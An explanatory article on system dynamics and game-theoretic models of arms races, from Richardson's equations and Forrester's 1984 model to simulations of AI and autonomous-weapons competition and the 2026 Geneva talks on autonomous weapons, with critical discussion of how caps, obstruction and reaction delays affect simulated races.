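# System dynamics models of AI competition and international governance

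## Feedback loops, coordination failure and the arms-race equations

System dynamics is a method for simulating how a system changes over time when its parts affect one another. A model consists of quantities that accumulate, rates that change them, delays between causes and effects, and feedback loops, through which a change in a quantity eventually affects that same quantity. The engineer Jay Forrester developed the method at MIT in the late 1950s to explain swings in factory employment. He and others later applied it to cities, the world economy and the nuclear arms race. In recent years, researchers have used it and closely related kinds of simulation to study how states and companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, and how laws and treaties might restrain that competition.

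System dynamics suits this subject because the parties to a race react to one another. One government's new weapon or data centre alarms another, whose response alarms the first. *System Dynamics Modeling in International Relations* (2019) lists interdependence, mutual interaction, information feedback and circular causality as the traits of problems that fit the method, and an arms race has all of them. The classic mathematical account of arms races is older than system dynamics. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began it during the First World War, and modellers of AI competition still build on his equations.

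### Stocks, flows and loops

When two rival states build missiles against each other, each state's missiles are a stock, a quantity that accumulates. Deliveries of new missiles and the scrapping of old ones are flows, the rates at which the stock rises or falls. People often confuse stocks with flows, which matters for treaties. Suppose one state owns 1,000 missiles that last twenty years on average, so it scraps about 50 a year. If it agrees to freeze its purchases at 80 a year, its arsenal will keep growing until it levels off at 1,600, when scrapping matches buying. Kreutzer made this point in *A Microcomputer Workshop Exploring The Dynamics of Arms Races* in 1985, after a defence contractor who tried his simulation remarked that a country needs constant replacement orders just to stay even. Freezing spending, the number of weapons and their destructive power are three different agreements.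 The same arithmetic applies to computing power, where the total number of chips can keep growing under a cap on yearly purchases.

A delay is the time between a cause and its effect. A's intelligence service needs months to notice that B has opened a new production line, and A's factories need years to respond.

Modellers draw causal loop diagrams to show how such influences connect, using arrows to join the variables. A plus sign on an arrow means that the effect moves in the same direction as the cause, and a minus sign means that it moves in the opposite direction. More arms in A raise the threat that B perceives (plus), so B acquires more arms (plus), which raises the threat that A perceives (plus) and leads A to acquire still more (plus). This is a reinforcing loop, because it amplifies whatever change started it. Each country also has a balancing loop, which counteracts the change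 that started it. More arms in A raise its maintenance costs (plus), which reduce its new purchases (minus) and leave it with fewer arms than it would otherwise have had. A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if the number is odd.

The signs show the direction of each influence but not its strength, and the system's behaviour depends on both. White (1981), in *Elements of Control in Alliance Force Development*, drew diagrams of this kind for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the two military alliances of the Cold War. Where journalists saw runaway growth, White thought it more reasonable to assume that each alliance was steering towards a goal, even if neither could say exactly what it was. Settling that disagreement takes equations with numbers in them as well as a diagram.

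### Why rivals arm when neither wants to

Two governments may both prefer a world with fewer weapons and still build more. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe, and they respond in kind, a problem known as the security dilemma. Between the world wars, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes. A navy that large also threatened every country with a coast it could raid or trade it could cut off, largely regardless of what Britain intended.

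Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, reduces the situation to a table. Each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to arm. Arming while the other holds back is called defection, which means breaking or refusing a shared restraint to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Jervis compared two games that differ only in how a state ranks the top two outcomes.

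| Outcome for state A | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| A arms, B holds back | 1st choice | 2nd choice |
| Both hold back | 2nd choice | 1st choice |
| Both arm | 3rd choice | 3rd choice |
| A holds back, B arms | 4th choice | 4th choice |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore arm and get their third choice, although mutual restraint would have given both their second. This is a coordination failure, meaning that all parties would prefer another outcome they could reach together, but none gains by changing course alone. The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together or chase rabbits separately. Both sides can end up arming in this game too, but mutual restraint is also stable because a state that trusts its rival gains nothing by cheating. Reassurance is therefore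 the remedy for a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma requires different payoffs or repeated interaction between the players.

Governments do think this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The writer thought Britain would gain if it built alone, would be no better off if Russia built as well, and would be much worse off if only Russia built, so he favoured building. He did not list the possibility that neither country would build.

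Researchers now apply the same tools to AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. The outcome depends on how bad the states think a loss of control would be compared with the prize for winning. If they think it would be relatively mild, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the two are nearly level. If they think it would be worse, the game becomes one of trust, in which mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. If they think it would be worse still, only mutual pausing is stable. When one state is far ahead, there are also some conditions under which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

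This map is useful but static. The gap between the states and the cost of catastrophe are exogenous, meaning the modeller sets them from outside. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because open letters and opinion polls indicate rising fear of AI, but their model doesn't generate that rise. In a feedback model such quantities are endogenous, meaning the model determines them. A year of racing widens or closes the gap, an accident changes what governments fear, and these changes shape the next year's decisions. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma does add time, and Jervis points out that defection is then no longer the only rational choice. But each round of the standard repeated game has the same payoffs, whereas real weapons and chips carry over from one year to the next.

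Delay matters for the same reason. Jervis observes that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming out of fear. How long it can safely wait depends on how fast the rival can build and how soon anyone would notice, and a one-shot game does not represent either quantity.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, and his work on arms races became widely known only after his death, with the publication of *Arms and Insecurity* in 1960. Write x for A's arms and y for B's. His equations are

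dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each line is a flow, the rate at which a stock of arms is changing. The term ky is A's reaction to B. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and k measures how strongly A reacts. The term −ax is what Richardson called fatigue and expense, the slowing effect of A's existing arms on further building. The constant g is A's grievance, which is positive when A is dissatisfied and negative when it is content, regardless of how many arms B has. The letters l, b and h are the corresponding parameters for B. Together, k and l form the reinforcing loop between the two countries, while a and b each represent a balancing loop inside one country, and g and h are exogenous.

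Arms stop changing when both rates are zero, that is, when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. Solving the pair gives the resting point:

x₀ = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y₀ = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

Whether the two states ever settle there is a separate matter. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from the resting point. The grievances cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Solutions that grow or shrink as e^(λt) exist when (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or

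λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0.

Both roots of this quadratic are real. Their sum is −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both roots are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab is less than kl, one root is positive and the disturbance grows exponentially. The race therefore settles down only if the product of the two restraint coefficients exceeds the product of the two reaction coefficients. Grievances shift the equilibrium but do not affect its stability.

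For example, suppose both restraints are 1 (a = b = 1, per year), both grievances are 1 (g = h = 1), and the states react equally strongly (k = l). The resting point is then 1/(1 − k), so both sides settle at 10 units of arms when k = 0.9 and at 2 when k = 0.5. When k = 1.1, the formula gives −10, which is impossible, and both arsenals grow without limit. The table shows each race starting from zero.

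| Arms of each state after | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 0.9 | k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 years | 2.0 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| In the long run | 2 | 10 | no limit |

The 10 is the sum of the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, whose first term is the 1 unit each state would hold because of grievance alone. Each state responds to the other's 1 unit with a further 0.9, to that 0.9 with 0.81, and so on. Nine tenths of each arsenal is therefore a response to the other arsenal. Richardson suspected something similar of real arms races, and thought that much of what people condemn as aggression is only defensiveness. The first row of the table shows that after one year the two races have such similar totals that an observer could not tell which one will level off.

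### A treaty as a change in the coefficients

Most arms treaties set stocks, such as how many missiles each side must scrap or may keep. In Richardson's equations, stocks are usually the wrong thing to change. If both sides destroy all their weapons, x and y are zero, but dx/dt equals g and dy/dt equals h, so building starts again at once. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, quotes Richardson as saying that mutual disarmament "without satisfaction is not permanent".

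In the earlier example, two states were at rest with 10 units of arms each and k = 0.9. If a treaty makes each state scrap 8 units but changes nothing else, they rebuild half of what they scrapped in about seven years and eventually return to 10. If the treaty instead leaves the weapons alone and lowers both reaction coefficients, k and l, to 0.5, perhaps because inspections give each side less reason to assume the worst, arms fall to 2.7 units each after five years and eventually to 2, without any scheduled cuts. A treaty could also raise a and b by making weapons more expensive to keep, or lower g and h by settling the quarrel behind the race. All of these changes move the resting point, but only changes in a, b, k or l can make an unstable race stable.

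There is an important exception when the reactions are strong (k = l = 1.1) but both sides are content (g = h = −1). The resting point is again 10, but it is now unstable. Two states with 11 units each will race, although neither has any grievance, while two states with 9 units each will disarm. A modest cut in stocks will therefore turn the race into disarmament, provided it takes both sides below 10.

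Richardson believed that Europe had been near such a threshold before 1914. He added up the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and plotted the yearly increase against the total. He expected a straight line because he treated trade between the two alliances as the opposite of a threat and assumed that both had the same reaction coefficient, k, and fatigue coefficient, a. His four points lay very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year, his estimate of k − a. The line reaches zero growth at a total of about £195 million. On that reading, goodwill between the alliances would have offset £195 million of arms spending, about £4 million less than they spent in 1909.

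Four data points are little evidence. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, raises a deeper problem: exponential growth would look the same if each country's arms industry were driving it from within, or if both countries were reacting to a third. Recent work still uses Richardson's threshold. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses two coupled equations of Richardson's family to model a race between attackers and defenders who both have AI, with a threshold between containment and runaway. The outcome depends on how much prevention the defenders can carry out, compared with how fast new capability creates new ways to cause a catastrophe.

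A treaty between two states may also fail because of a third. Smith notes that every pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not. If each country has a restraint of 1 and a reaction of 0.6 to each rival, the arms levels of any two alone would settle, since the product of their reactions (0.36) is less than the product of their restraints (1). With all three, each country's combined reaction to its two rivals is 1.2, which exceeds its restraint, and their arms grow without limit.

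### Forrester's method and the 1984 model

Forrester came to social systems from control engineering. During the Second World War he worked at MIT on servomechanisms, devices that aim a radar antenna or a gun by continually correcting the error in its direction. In 1956 he joined MIT's new management school. Forrester recalls in *The beginning of system dynamics* that people from General Electric were puzzled that their household appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later had to lay off half their workers. The business cycle did not seem to fully explain this. Forrester learned how the company made hiring and inventory decisions, ruled notebook columns for inventories, employees and orders, and calculated week by week what those rules would produce. Employment could swing even when customers' orders stayed constant, because the company's own policies created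 the instability. This became the founding idea of system dynamics. A colleague soon wrote a program that turned such equations into computer code.

In October 1983 Forrester went to Moscow to discuss how system dynamics might apply to social problems, and found some interest in the forces behind arms races. Back at MIT in the spring of 1984, he built a small arms-race model with suggestions from his colleagues John Sterman and Peter Senge. Kreutzer and Sterman turned it into a workshop for students, officials and the general public. Kreutzer places the model in the tradition of Richardson, with several additions. Each state compares its own arms with its estimate of the rival's, sets a target, and orders enough to close the gap. The model keeps actual arms separate from perceived arms, and weapons go through development before they enter the stockpile, where they age.

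The workshop began from a calm state, with 100 units of arms on each side, accurate intelligence, and two governments that wanted only parity. Participants then changed one thing at a time. When A overestimated B's arms by 10% and B was free to respond, both arsenals grow, although each government still wanted no more than parity. They grew faster if A also wanted a 10% margin of superiority. In one run, B decided in year 30 to accept 25% fewer arms than A, and both arsenals slowly declined. With what Kreutzer considered more realistic settings for A, the same concession no longer worked. When both governments aimed to hold 15% less than the other, arms still increased, because each side's errors in judging its own strength and the other's outweighed the intended cut. Since 1/0.85 is about 1.18, a state that aims for 85% of its rival's arms will still try to outbuild it if it overrates the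 rival, relative to itself, by more than about 18%. The totals fell only when both governments aimed for half of the other's level.

These runs also bear on a variant that Richardson tried, in which each state reacts to the difference between the two arsenals, y − x, instead of to the rival's arsenal alone. He rejected it because it is always stable, and arms races do occur. Governments in the 1984 model also react to the difference, but they measure it wrongly, and this produces races. For treaty design, this suggests that better information, through inspection and shared data, may prevent races that a promise of restraint cannot. However, the simulations show only what follows from the model's assumptions. Kreutzer described them as an exercise and not an analysis of the real system, and the workshop started from neutral or even incorrect values so that participants would correct them.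 *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes, 2024) has since extended this line of models to autonomous weapons.

### What delay does to stability

Richardson's states react instantly. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, let them react late, to arms as they stood a time τ ago:

dx/dt = k·y(t − τ) − a·x(t − τ) + g

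and likewise for y. The condition ab > kl is still necessary, but it no longer suffices. Writing D for ab − kl, they proved that the resting point is stable only if τ is below

π((a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)) / 4D.

For the two equal states with a = b = 1, this reduces to π/(2(1 + k)). The longest safe delay is about 1.05 years when k = 0.5 and about 0.83 years (ten months) when k = 0.9. With k = 0.9, the race still settles at 10 if both governments act on figures that are six months old, but it does not settle if the figures are a year old. An earlier result by Hill put the limit three times too high.

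Delayed information makes each state overshoot. State A sees that it is behind and orders more arms, and by the time the figures show that it has caught up, it has already gone too far. State B does the same half a cycle later. In the equations for equal states, the gap between them swings, so that each overtakes the other in turn by a growing margin, while their combined total still settles towards its old level. How the swings end depends on how hostility changes at high levels of armament. Faria and Martynyuk show that if hostility tapers off, the states can fall into a lasting cycle of build-up and détente, and if it accelerates, the race can escalate out of control.

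Stronger restraint shortens the safe delay, because a government that cuts hard on the basis of old figures overshoots, just as it would when expanding. With equal states, the longest safe delay is π/(2(a + k)), so doubling the restraint coefficient a from 1 to 2 at k = 0.9 reduces it from 0.83 years to 0.54.

This result depends on which responses are delayed. Faria and Martynyuk delay each state's response to its own arms as well as to its rival's. If each state instead knows its own arsenal and feels the cost at once, and only its information about its rival is out of date, then ab > kl guarantees stability for any delay, because the delayed reaction is never strong enough to overcome the immediate restraint. Their conclusion that peace is impossible beyond a certain reaction time, even if both sides want it, therefore holds for states that respond slowly to their own arms. Budget cycles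 and long construction times make some lag of that kind likely, but it is still an assumption, and the size of the danger depends on it.

### Three recurring structures

People who work with causal loop diagrams use the term "system archetypes" for a few small structures that recur in very different fields. The arms race is an example of the archetype called escalation. Each side runs a balancing loop to close the gap it perceives, and the two balancing loops together form a reinforcing loop. White's goal-seeking alliances and the journalists' runaway race can both be accurate, because White describes the individual balancing loops and the journalists describe the reinforcing loop they form.

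In the eroding goals archetype, actual performance falls short of a standard, and the parties can close the gap by doing better or, more quickly, by lowering the standard. If A and B agree on a ceiling of 5 units, drift up to 6 and then renegotiate the ceiling to 6, the violation disappears and the next one becomes easier. In shifting the burden, a quick remedy relieves a symptom and so reduces the pressure for a lasting cure. For example, an emergency summit after every crisis may calm both governments enough for them to put off the inspections that would have prevented the next crisis. An archetype is a hypothesis about structure and does not specify magnitudes, so an analyst who recognises one still has to show that its loops are strong enough to matter in the case at hand.

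### States that do not stop to think

Richardson acknowledged that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In the model, state A does not anticipate how state B will respond to its next purchase, though a government that foresaw the response might decide against buying. The states also cannot bargain. A cannot propose a cut in return for access to B's factories, or threaten to build unless B stops. Some economists have tried to add this reasoning by deriving similar equations from explicit military objectives, as Michael Intriligator did for nuclear war in 1975. Other critics reject the premise that states respond mainly to each other. Dieter Senghaas, for example, held that weapons programmes follow domestic imperatives.

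The evidence partly supports the critics. Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type in military spending. India and Pakistan were among the better cases from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship then seems to have broken down, at about the time both became nuclear powers. The coefficients are also hard to interpret, even once estimated. The restraint coefficient *a* might measure economic exhaustion, the speed at which a country adjusts to a target, or bureaucratic inertia, and a treaty would have to act differently on each. Smith also cites an argument by Dagobert Brito and Intriligator that the equations fail for new military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition brings more advantage than the last. Such a race can have several resting points, and arms control might move it from a high one to a low one.

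A treaty can be represented as a change in coefficients, but the modeller has to impose that change. The equations don't explain why two hostile governments would agree to lower k or keep to the agreement afterwards. In newer models of agreements on computing power, the states bargain instead.

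## A simulated arms race in autonomous weapons

Forrester's 1984 model tracks how many weapons each side has, but not how good they are. Quality matters for weapons that run on AI, because a drone that finds its own target is a very different threat from one that needs a pilot. Laura Wilmes extended the model to cover quality as well while writing her master's thesis at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research. *Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) sets out the full model, and she and her TNO supervisor, Rob van Waas, published a shorter paper on it in 2024. They wanted to find out when two rival states race to acquire autonomous military systems, such as drones and unmanned ground vehicles, and which policies could prevent a race or decide who wins it.

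### Two unequal nations

Nation A begins the simulation as the hegemon, or dominant power, and nation B is a rising power. Both are fictitious, although Wilmes reads A as the more Western. A has the larger economy, more weapons and better technology, while B's economy usually grows faster. Wilmes represents A's stricter ethical standards for human control by giving it more operators per system (0.5 to 10, against 0.01 to 2 for B) and longer operator training. At the midpoints of those ranges, A needs about five times as many operators as B for the same fleet. The model therefore treats ethics mainly as a staffing requirement. A's extra operators also make it look more threatening to B, because each nation counts the other's personnel when judging its strength.

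Each nation in the model has its own copy of three subsystems. In the planning subsystem, a nation divides its defence budget between autonomous systems, other weapons and personnel. If the money does not cover the autonomous systems it wants, it spends a larger share of its GDP on defence.

The build-up subsystem keeps the structure of Forrester's model. Each nation sets its target fleet size by multiplying its estimate of the rival's fleet by the margin of superiority it wants. The estimate arrives three to nine months late and can be about 25% too high or too low. The margin depends on how the two nations compare in technology, personnel and other weapons, so a nation facing better systems wants more of its own.

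The technology subsystem tracks the average quality of each fleet, which consists of technological sophistication and level of autonomy. Wilmes measures autonomy on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the human decides everything without help. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion once a human approves it, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. New systems enter a fleet with the technology current at the time, and when old systems retire, their technology no longer counts toward the average.

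This averaging favours B. Suppose A has 3,000 systems at an average quality level of 2, and B has 800 at an average of 1. If each adds 500 new systems at level 6, A's average rises to 2.6 and B's to 2.9. B overtakes A because it has fewer old systems to lower its average.

The model treats economic growth and scientific progress as exogenous. Each nation's GDP grows at a fixed rate, and AI improves along an S-shaped curve regardless of how hard the two nations race. Wilmes points out that civilian demand drives much of AI research anyway. But these assumptions exclude a reinforcing loop, in which military spending speeds up AI, and a balancing loop, in which heavy spending slows the economy, like Richardson's fatigue and expense. The lack of this balancing loop probably helps explain why, in more than a quarter of the runs, at least one nation ends up spending over 46% of its GDP on defence.

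### Five thousand runs

Most of the numbers such a model needs are unknown, for example how quickly a future government will react to a rival's drones. Wilmes therefore used exploratory modelling, which runs a model over thousands of combinations of uncertain inputs to find the conditions under which each outcome occurs, without predicting which one will. She gave more than 60 inputs a range instead of a single value. For instance, A's economy starts between $2 trillion and $20 trillion, and B's between $0.8 trillion and $2 trillion. With every input at its midpoint, B's economy grows from about an eighth of A's to about a third over the 30 simulated years.

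She then ran the model 5,000 times, choosing the inputs by Latin hypercube sampling. This method divides each input's range into 5,000 equal slices, uses every slice exactly once, and combines the slices of different inputs at random. It covers each input's range evenly, but not every combination of inputs. Even if each of 60 inputs could only be "high" or "low", there would be more than a billion billion combinations, so 5,000 runs are a sparse sample of the model's possible behavior.

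A run counts as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rises by more than 50% within five years. Wilmes measures spending as a share of GDP, so a fast-growing country has to raise its spending by much more than 50% in money terms to qualify. If B's economy grows by 7.5% a year, for example, its spending has to more than double. Because the threshold is relative, a rise from 1% to 1.6% of GDP qualifies, but a rise of more percentage points, from 5% to 7%, does not.

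### How a race starts

Around 40% of the runs without any policy produced a race. In about 79% of those races both nations passed the 50% mark, in about 13% only B did, and in about 9% only A did.

A typical race begins with B far behind. B sees the gap and invests, and the average quality of its fleet rises quickly because the fleet is small and new. A largely ignores the size of B's fleet as long as its own systems are clearly better. When B comes close to A in quality or overtakes it, A starts ordering systems in bulk, and B does the same. If A holds a narrow lead, spending levels off. Otherwise, spending can keep rising until the simulation ends. Races are rare when neither nation reacts quickly and B cannot build good systems without a large staff to run them.

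Wilmes decides the winner by multiplying the number of systems each nation has in year 30 by their average effectiveness. Nation A wins half of the runs without a race but only about a quarter of the races. When A does win a race, it usually procures systems faster than nation B. When B wins, A usually needs an especially large number of operators.

According to the longer report, about two thirds of the races behind the 40% figure involve a nation that spends more than 46% of GDP on defence, and every run with such extreme spending is a race. The 2024 paper mentions this caveat only in passing. Excluding these runs as unrealistic leaves a set in which only about one in six is a race. Wilmes keeps them because they may still indicate the conditions in which competition escalates, even if the spending amounts are not credible.

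### What the policies do

Wilmes tested two kinds of policy. One is a cap, under which A and B agree to keep their systems at or below level 5, which she equates with meaningful human control. The cap starts at the beginning of the simulation, in year 15, or when either nation reaches level 5.

The other is obstruction. When B's fleet matches A's in numbers, A cuts off B's funding for autonomous systems. When it matches A's in quality, A cuts off B's supply of skilled researchers and critical components. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that A could turn B's public against "killer robots", organise embargoes or hire B's scientists away. They also mention assassination, citing the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

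In the 2024 paper, 40% of runs without a policy lead to a race. That share falls to 29% with the cap, 10% when A obstructs B, and zero when each obstructs the other. A wins 26% of the races without a policy, 12% with the cap, and 87% when it obstructs B.

The 29% figure is the average for the three versions of the cap, which perform differently. The 26% figure is the average of A's results in three types of race, weighted equally even though one type is far more common than the others. Weighting them by frequency gives 24%, which matches the figure in the 2023 report. The table uses that report's more detailed results, and its last column combines the other three columns to show how often A wins across all runs.

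| Policy | Runs with a race | A wins, if there is a race | A wins, if there is none | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 24% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from the start | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap from year 15 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap once a nation reaches level 5 | 32% | 10% | 48% | 36% |
| A obstructs B's quality | 35% | 18% | 54% | 41% |
| A obstructs B's funding | 14% | 54% | 68% | 66% |
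| A obstructs both | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| A and B obstruct each other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

Wilmes ran each policy 1,000 times, so differences of two or three percentage points in the first column could be chance.

The last column weakens the case against the cap. With a cap from the start, A wins about 40% of all runs, the same as with no policy. Wilmes and van Waas call the cap's results undesirable for A because A wins a smaller share of the races, but there are also fewer races, and A does better when there is no race. In the text of her report, Wilmes puts A's share of wins under a cap at about a third, which is lower than her table implies. Even on that figure, A loses about 67% of the time instead of 60%, so her statement that A loses twice as often is wrong.

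### Quality, quantity and the cap

The cap moves competition from quality to quantity because the two are substitutes, and a nation with better systems feels safe with fewer of them. Once both fleets have reached level 5, neither nation can pull ahead in autonomy, so the main way left to answer the other's purchases is to buy more systems. This favors B, which spends less on operators and training and can therefore buy more systems with the same budget. Less autonomous systems also need more operators, and A already needs more per system than B does, so some races under the cap are partly races to recruit operators.

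Wilmes and van Waas conclude from this that limiting quality makes arms races worse. In their own results, however, the number of races falls under every version of the cap. A likely reason is that races usually take off when B catches up with A in quality, and A has less reason to panic if B's systems cannot go beyond level 5. The shift to quantity can still cause races, but in these runs the cap prevents more races than that shift causes. The remaining races might still be larger, with more systems on each side, but the results for the cap cover only the number of races and who won them.

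The abstract contains a similar slip. Wilmes and van Waas write there that most runs lead to arms races, unless the hegemon keeps a strong economy and the rising nation cannot build high-tech systems, but races occur in only forty per cent of runs. The exception is doubtful too, because in the 2023 report A's economy grows faster than average in the runs with races and grows slowly only in the most extreme ones.

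### Why slower reactions help

Quick reactions are the most consistent feature of the simulated races. Each nation takes between 0.7 and 2 years to change the margin of superiority it wants, and races are more common when both take close to 0.7 years.

This is compatible with the results of Faria and Martynyuk, in whose equations longer delays make a race less stable, because the two kinds of delay are different. In their equations, states respond at full strength to old figures, so they overshoot. Wilmes's slower states have fairly recent figures but revise their ambitions gradually, which makes each round of the race smaller.

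A simplified pair of equal states shows the effect. Suppose each wants 10% more arms than the other and adjusts towards that goal at a rate of 1/T per year:

dx/dt = (1.1y − x)/T

and likewise for y. If they start level, both arsenals grow at a rate of 0.1/T. With T = 0.7 years, they double in five years. With T = 2 years, they grow by 28% in the same time, so if spending keeps pace with arms, only the faster pair passes the 50% test.

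The slower pair is still in an arms race, and after 30 years it has about 4.5 times the arms it started with. In Richardson's terms, T divides both the reaction and the restraint coefficients, so the product of the reaction coefficients exceeds the product of the restraint coefficients whatever the value of T. Slower reactions give governments time to negotiate, but the model doesn't include negotiation or any other use of that time. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a third party could use it to ease tensions.

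Reaction time also explains only some of the races. Wilmes used an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method, which searches for ranges of inputs where a chosen outcome is especially common. It identified a region where both nations react quickly, B is weakly armed, and B tends to overestimate A's fleet. About 85% of the runs in that region were races, but they made up less than a fifth of all the races in the sample. The rest arose from combinations of inputs that the algorithm could not describe as simply.

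### What the ranking of policies can show

Wilmes ranks the policies by regret, the difference between a policy's performance and that of the best alternative. Obstructing both funding and quality ranks first. Whether to treat this as advice depends on which of the two measures accounts for the result.

Cutting off B's funding reduces races from 40% to 14%, while cutting off its researchers and components reduces them only to 35%. The test for a race is a rise in defence spending, and cutting off funding directly prevents B from spending, so much of the success is close to true by definition. Wilmes acknowledges this about mutual obstruction, writing that the absence of races "is to be expected". The measures against quality, the ones that resemble export controls, leave A winning a smaller share of the races than it does with no policy. They can even raise B's spending, because less autonomous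 systems need more staff, whom B has to recruit and train.

Obstruction also has no drawbacks in the model and always works. A can sabotage B's budget or kill its scientists without making B any more hostile, because B's perception of A depends on what A owns, not on what A has done. In Richardson's equations, such acts would presumably raise B's grievance or its reaction coefficient. Wilmes and van Waas acknowledge that they omit these drawbacks and that the consequences of disruption could outweigh the benefit of avoiding a race. They also leave out diplomacy, negotiation, trade, alliances and confidence-building measures. Obstruction would do its damage through these channels, and a treaty would do most of its good through them, so the model favours obstruction by understating both its harm and the benefit of a treaty.

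The simulation also gives the cap an unrealistic advantage by assuming perfect compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell how autonomous a drone is, and new software could change its autonomy overnight. Wilmes therefore doubts that a cap could work at all.

The ranking can show how the race would respond if each policy worked exactly as its designers intended. This helps identify where intervention would most affect the simulated race, but it does not establish which policy a government should choose.

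The result for mutual obstruction may be useful to treaty designers. In the model, a nation that catches up with its rival or pulls ahead loses access to funds or technology until it falls back, which creates a balancing loop with a delay. In one run where only A obstructed, B's fleet overtook A's four times, and each time it shrank after A cut off the money, then grew again when A stopped obstructing. The equations do not distinguish between a limit that a rival imposes and one that both nations have agreed to, so a treaty with the same rule should produce the same runs. Wilmes and van Waas recommend studying whether cooperation could achieve similar results with fewer side effects. They did not simulate an agreed limit on the number of weapons, because they think the civilian drone market would defeat it. Yet if a cap on autonomy leads nations to compete on numbers instead, a combined limit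 on both is the obvious next policy to test.

### How far sampling answers the charge of guesswork

A weakness of the model is that most of its inputs are guesses. Wilmes estimated the delays, the training times and the number of operators per system, and adjusted the technology curves until they behaved as she expected. Exploratory modelling partly addresses this weakness, because if a policy reduces races for every plausible value of an input, it does not matter which value is correct. Comparisons between policies are also more reliable than the percentages themselves, because every policy is tested under the same range of conditions.

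The defence is weaker for the percentages, because the ranges are guesses too and the results depend heavily on them. When Wilmes tested extreme inputs, combining half of the lowest value with twice the highest, 75% of the runs became races. She also treated every value within a range as equally likely. For example, the share of its military budget that A initially devotes to autonomous systems can be anything from 0.1% to 90%, so in half of the runs A starts by spending more than 45% of its military budget on them, which no army does today. The 40% is a share of the combinations she sampled and doesn't measure how likely a real race is.

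Sampling also leaves the equations unchanged. All 5,000 runs assume that a step from level 1 to level 2 adds as much effectiveness as a step from level 9 to level 10, which Wilmes finds debatable. They hold each nation's bias about its rival constant for 30 years, although she notes that American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union changed over time. They also all reflect the views of the same group of Dutch experts, who worked in or around defence. Testing these choices would take several models with different structures. Wilmes warns that a researcher who can label any number uncertain may not look hard enough for an accurate value.

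### The Geneva decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

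The rules under discussion are looser than the simulated cap. The convention's group of government experts had spent three years on a draft, its chair said in a United Nations transcript. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and tells states not to acquire weapons that they cannot use in accordance with the laws of war. By September 2026 the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Greece accepted the change but preferred the earlier wording, according to another United Nations transcript. In a further transcript, Turkey stated for the record that such phrases do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On Turkey's reading, a treaty could permit weapons well above the model's Level 5, which requires a human to approve the computer's suggestion before the computer acts.

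In a working paper for the experts' final session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. Wilmes's model cannot test these limits because it does not distinguish between systems by what they attack. It also does not distinguish between offensive and defensive uses, though she would have liked to test a limit based on that distinction.

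In the model, races still occur in 24% of runs when a cap applies from the start, and in 32% when it begins only after a nation has reached level 5. In one simulated case, the late cap took effect in year 24, when AI could already support level 7, and the systems in service took years to come back down. Activists at the Geneva talks said that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts. A treaty that the experts finish in 2028, and that states then need time to ratify, would resemble the late cap more than the early one. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country was one of seven that had proposed opening negotiations at once.

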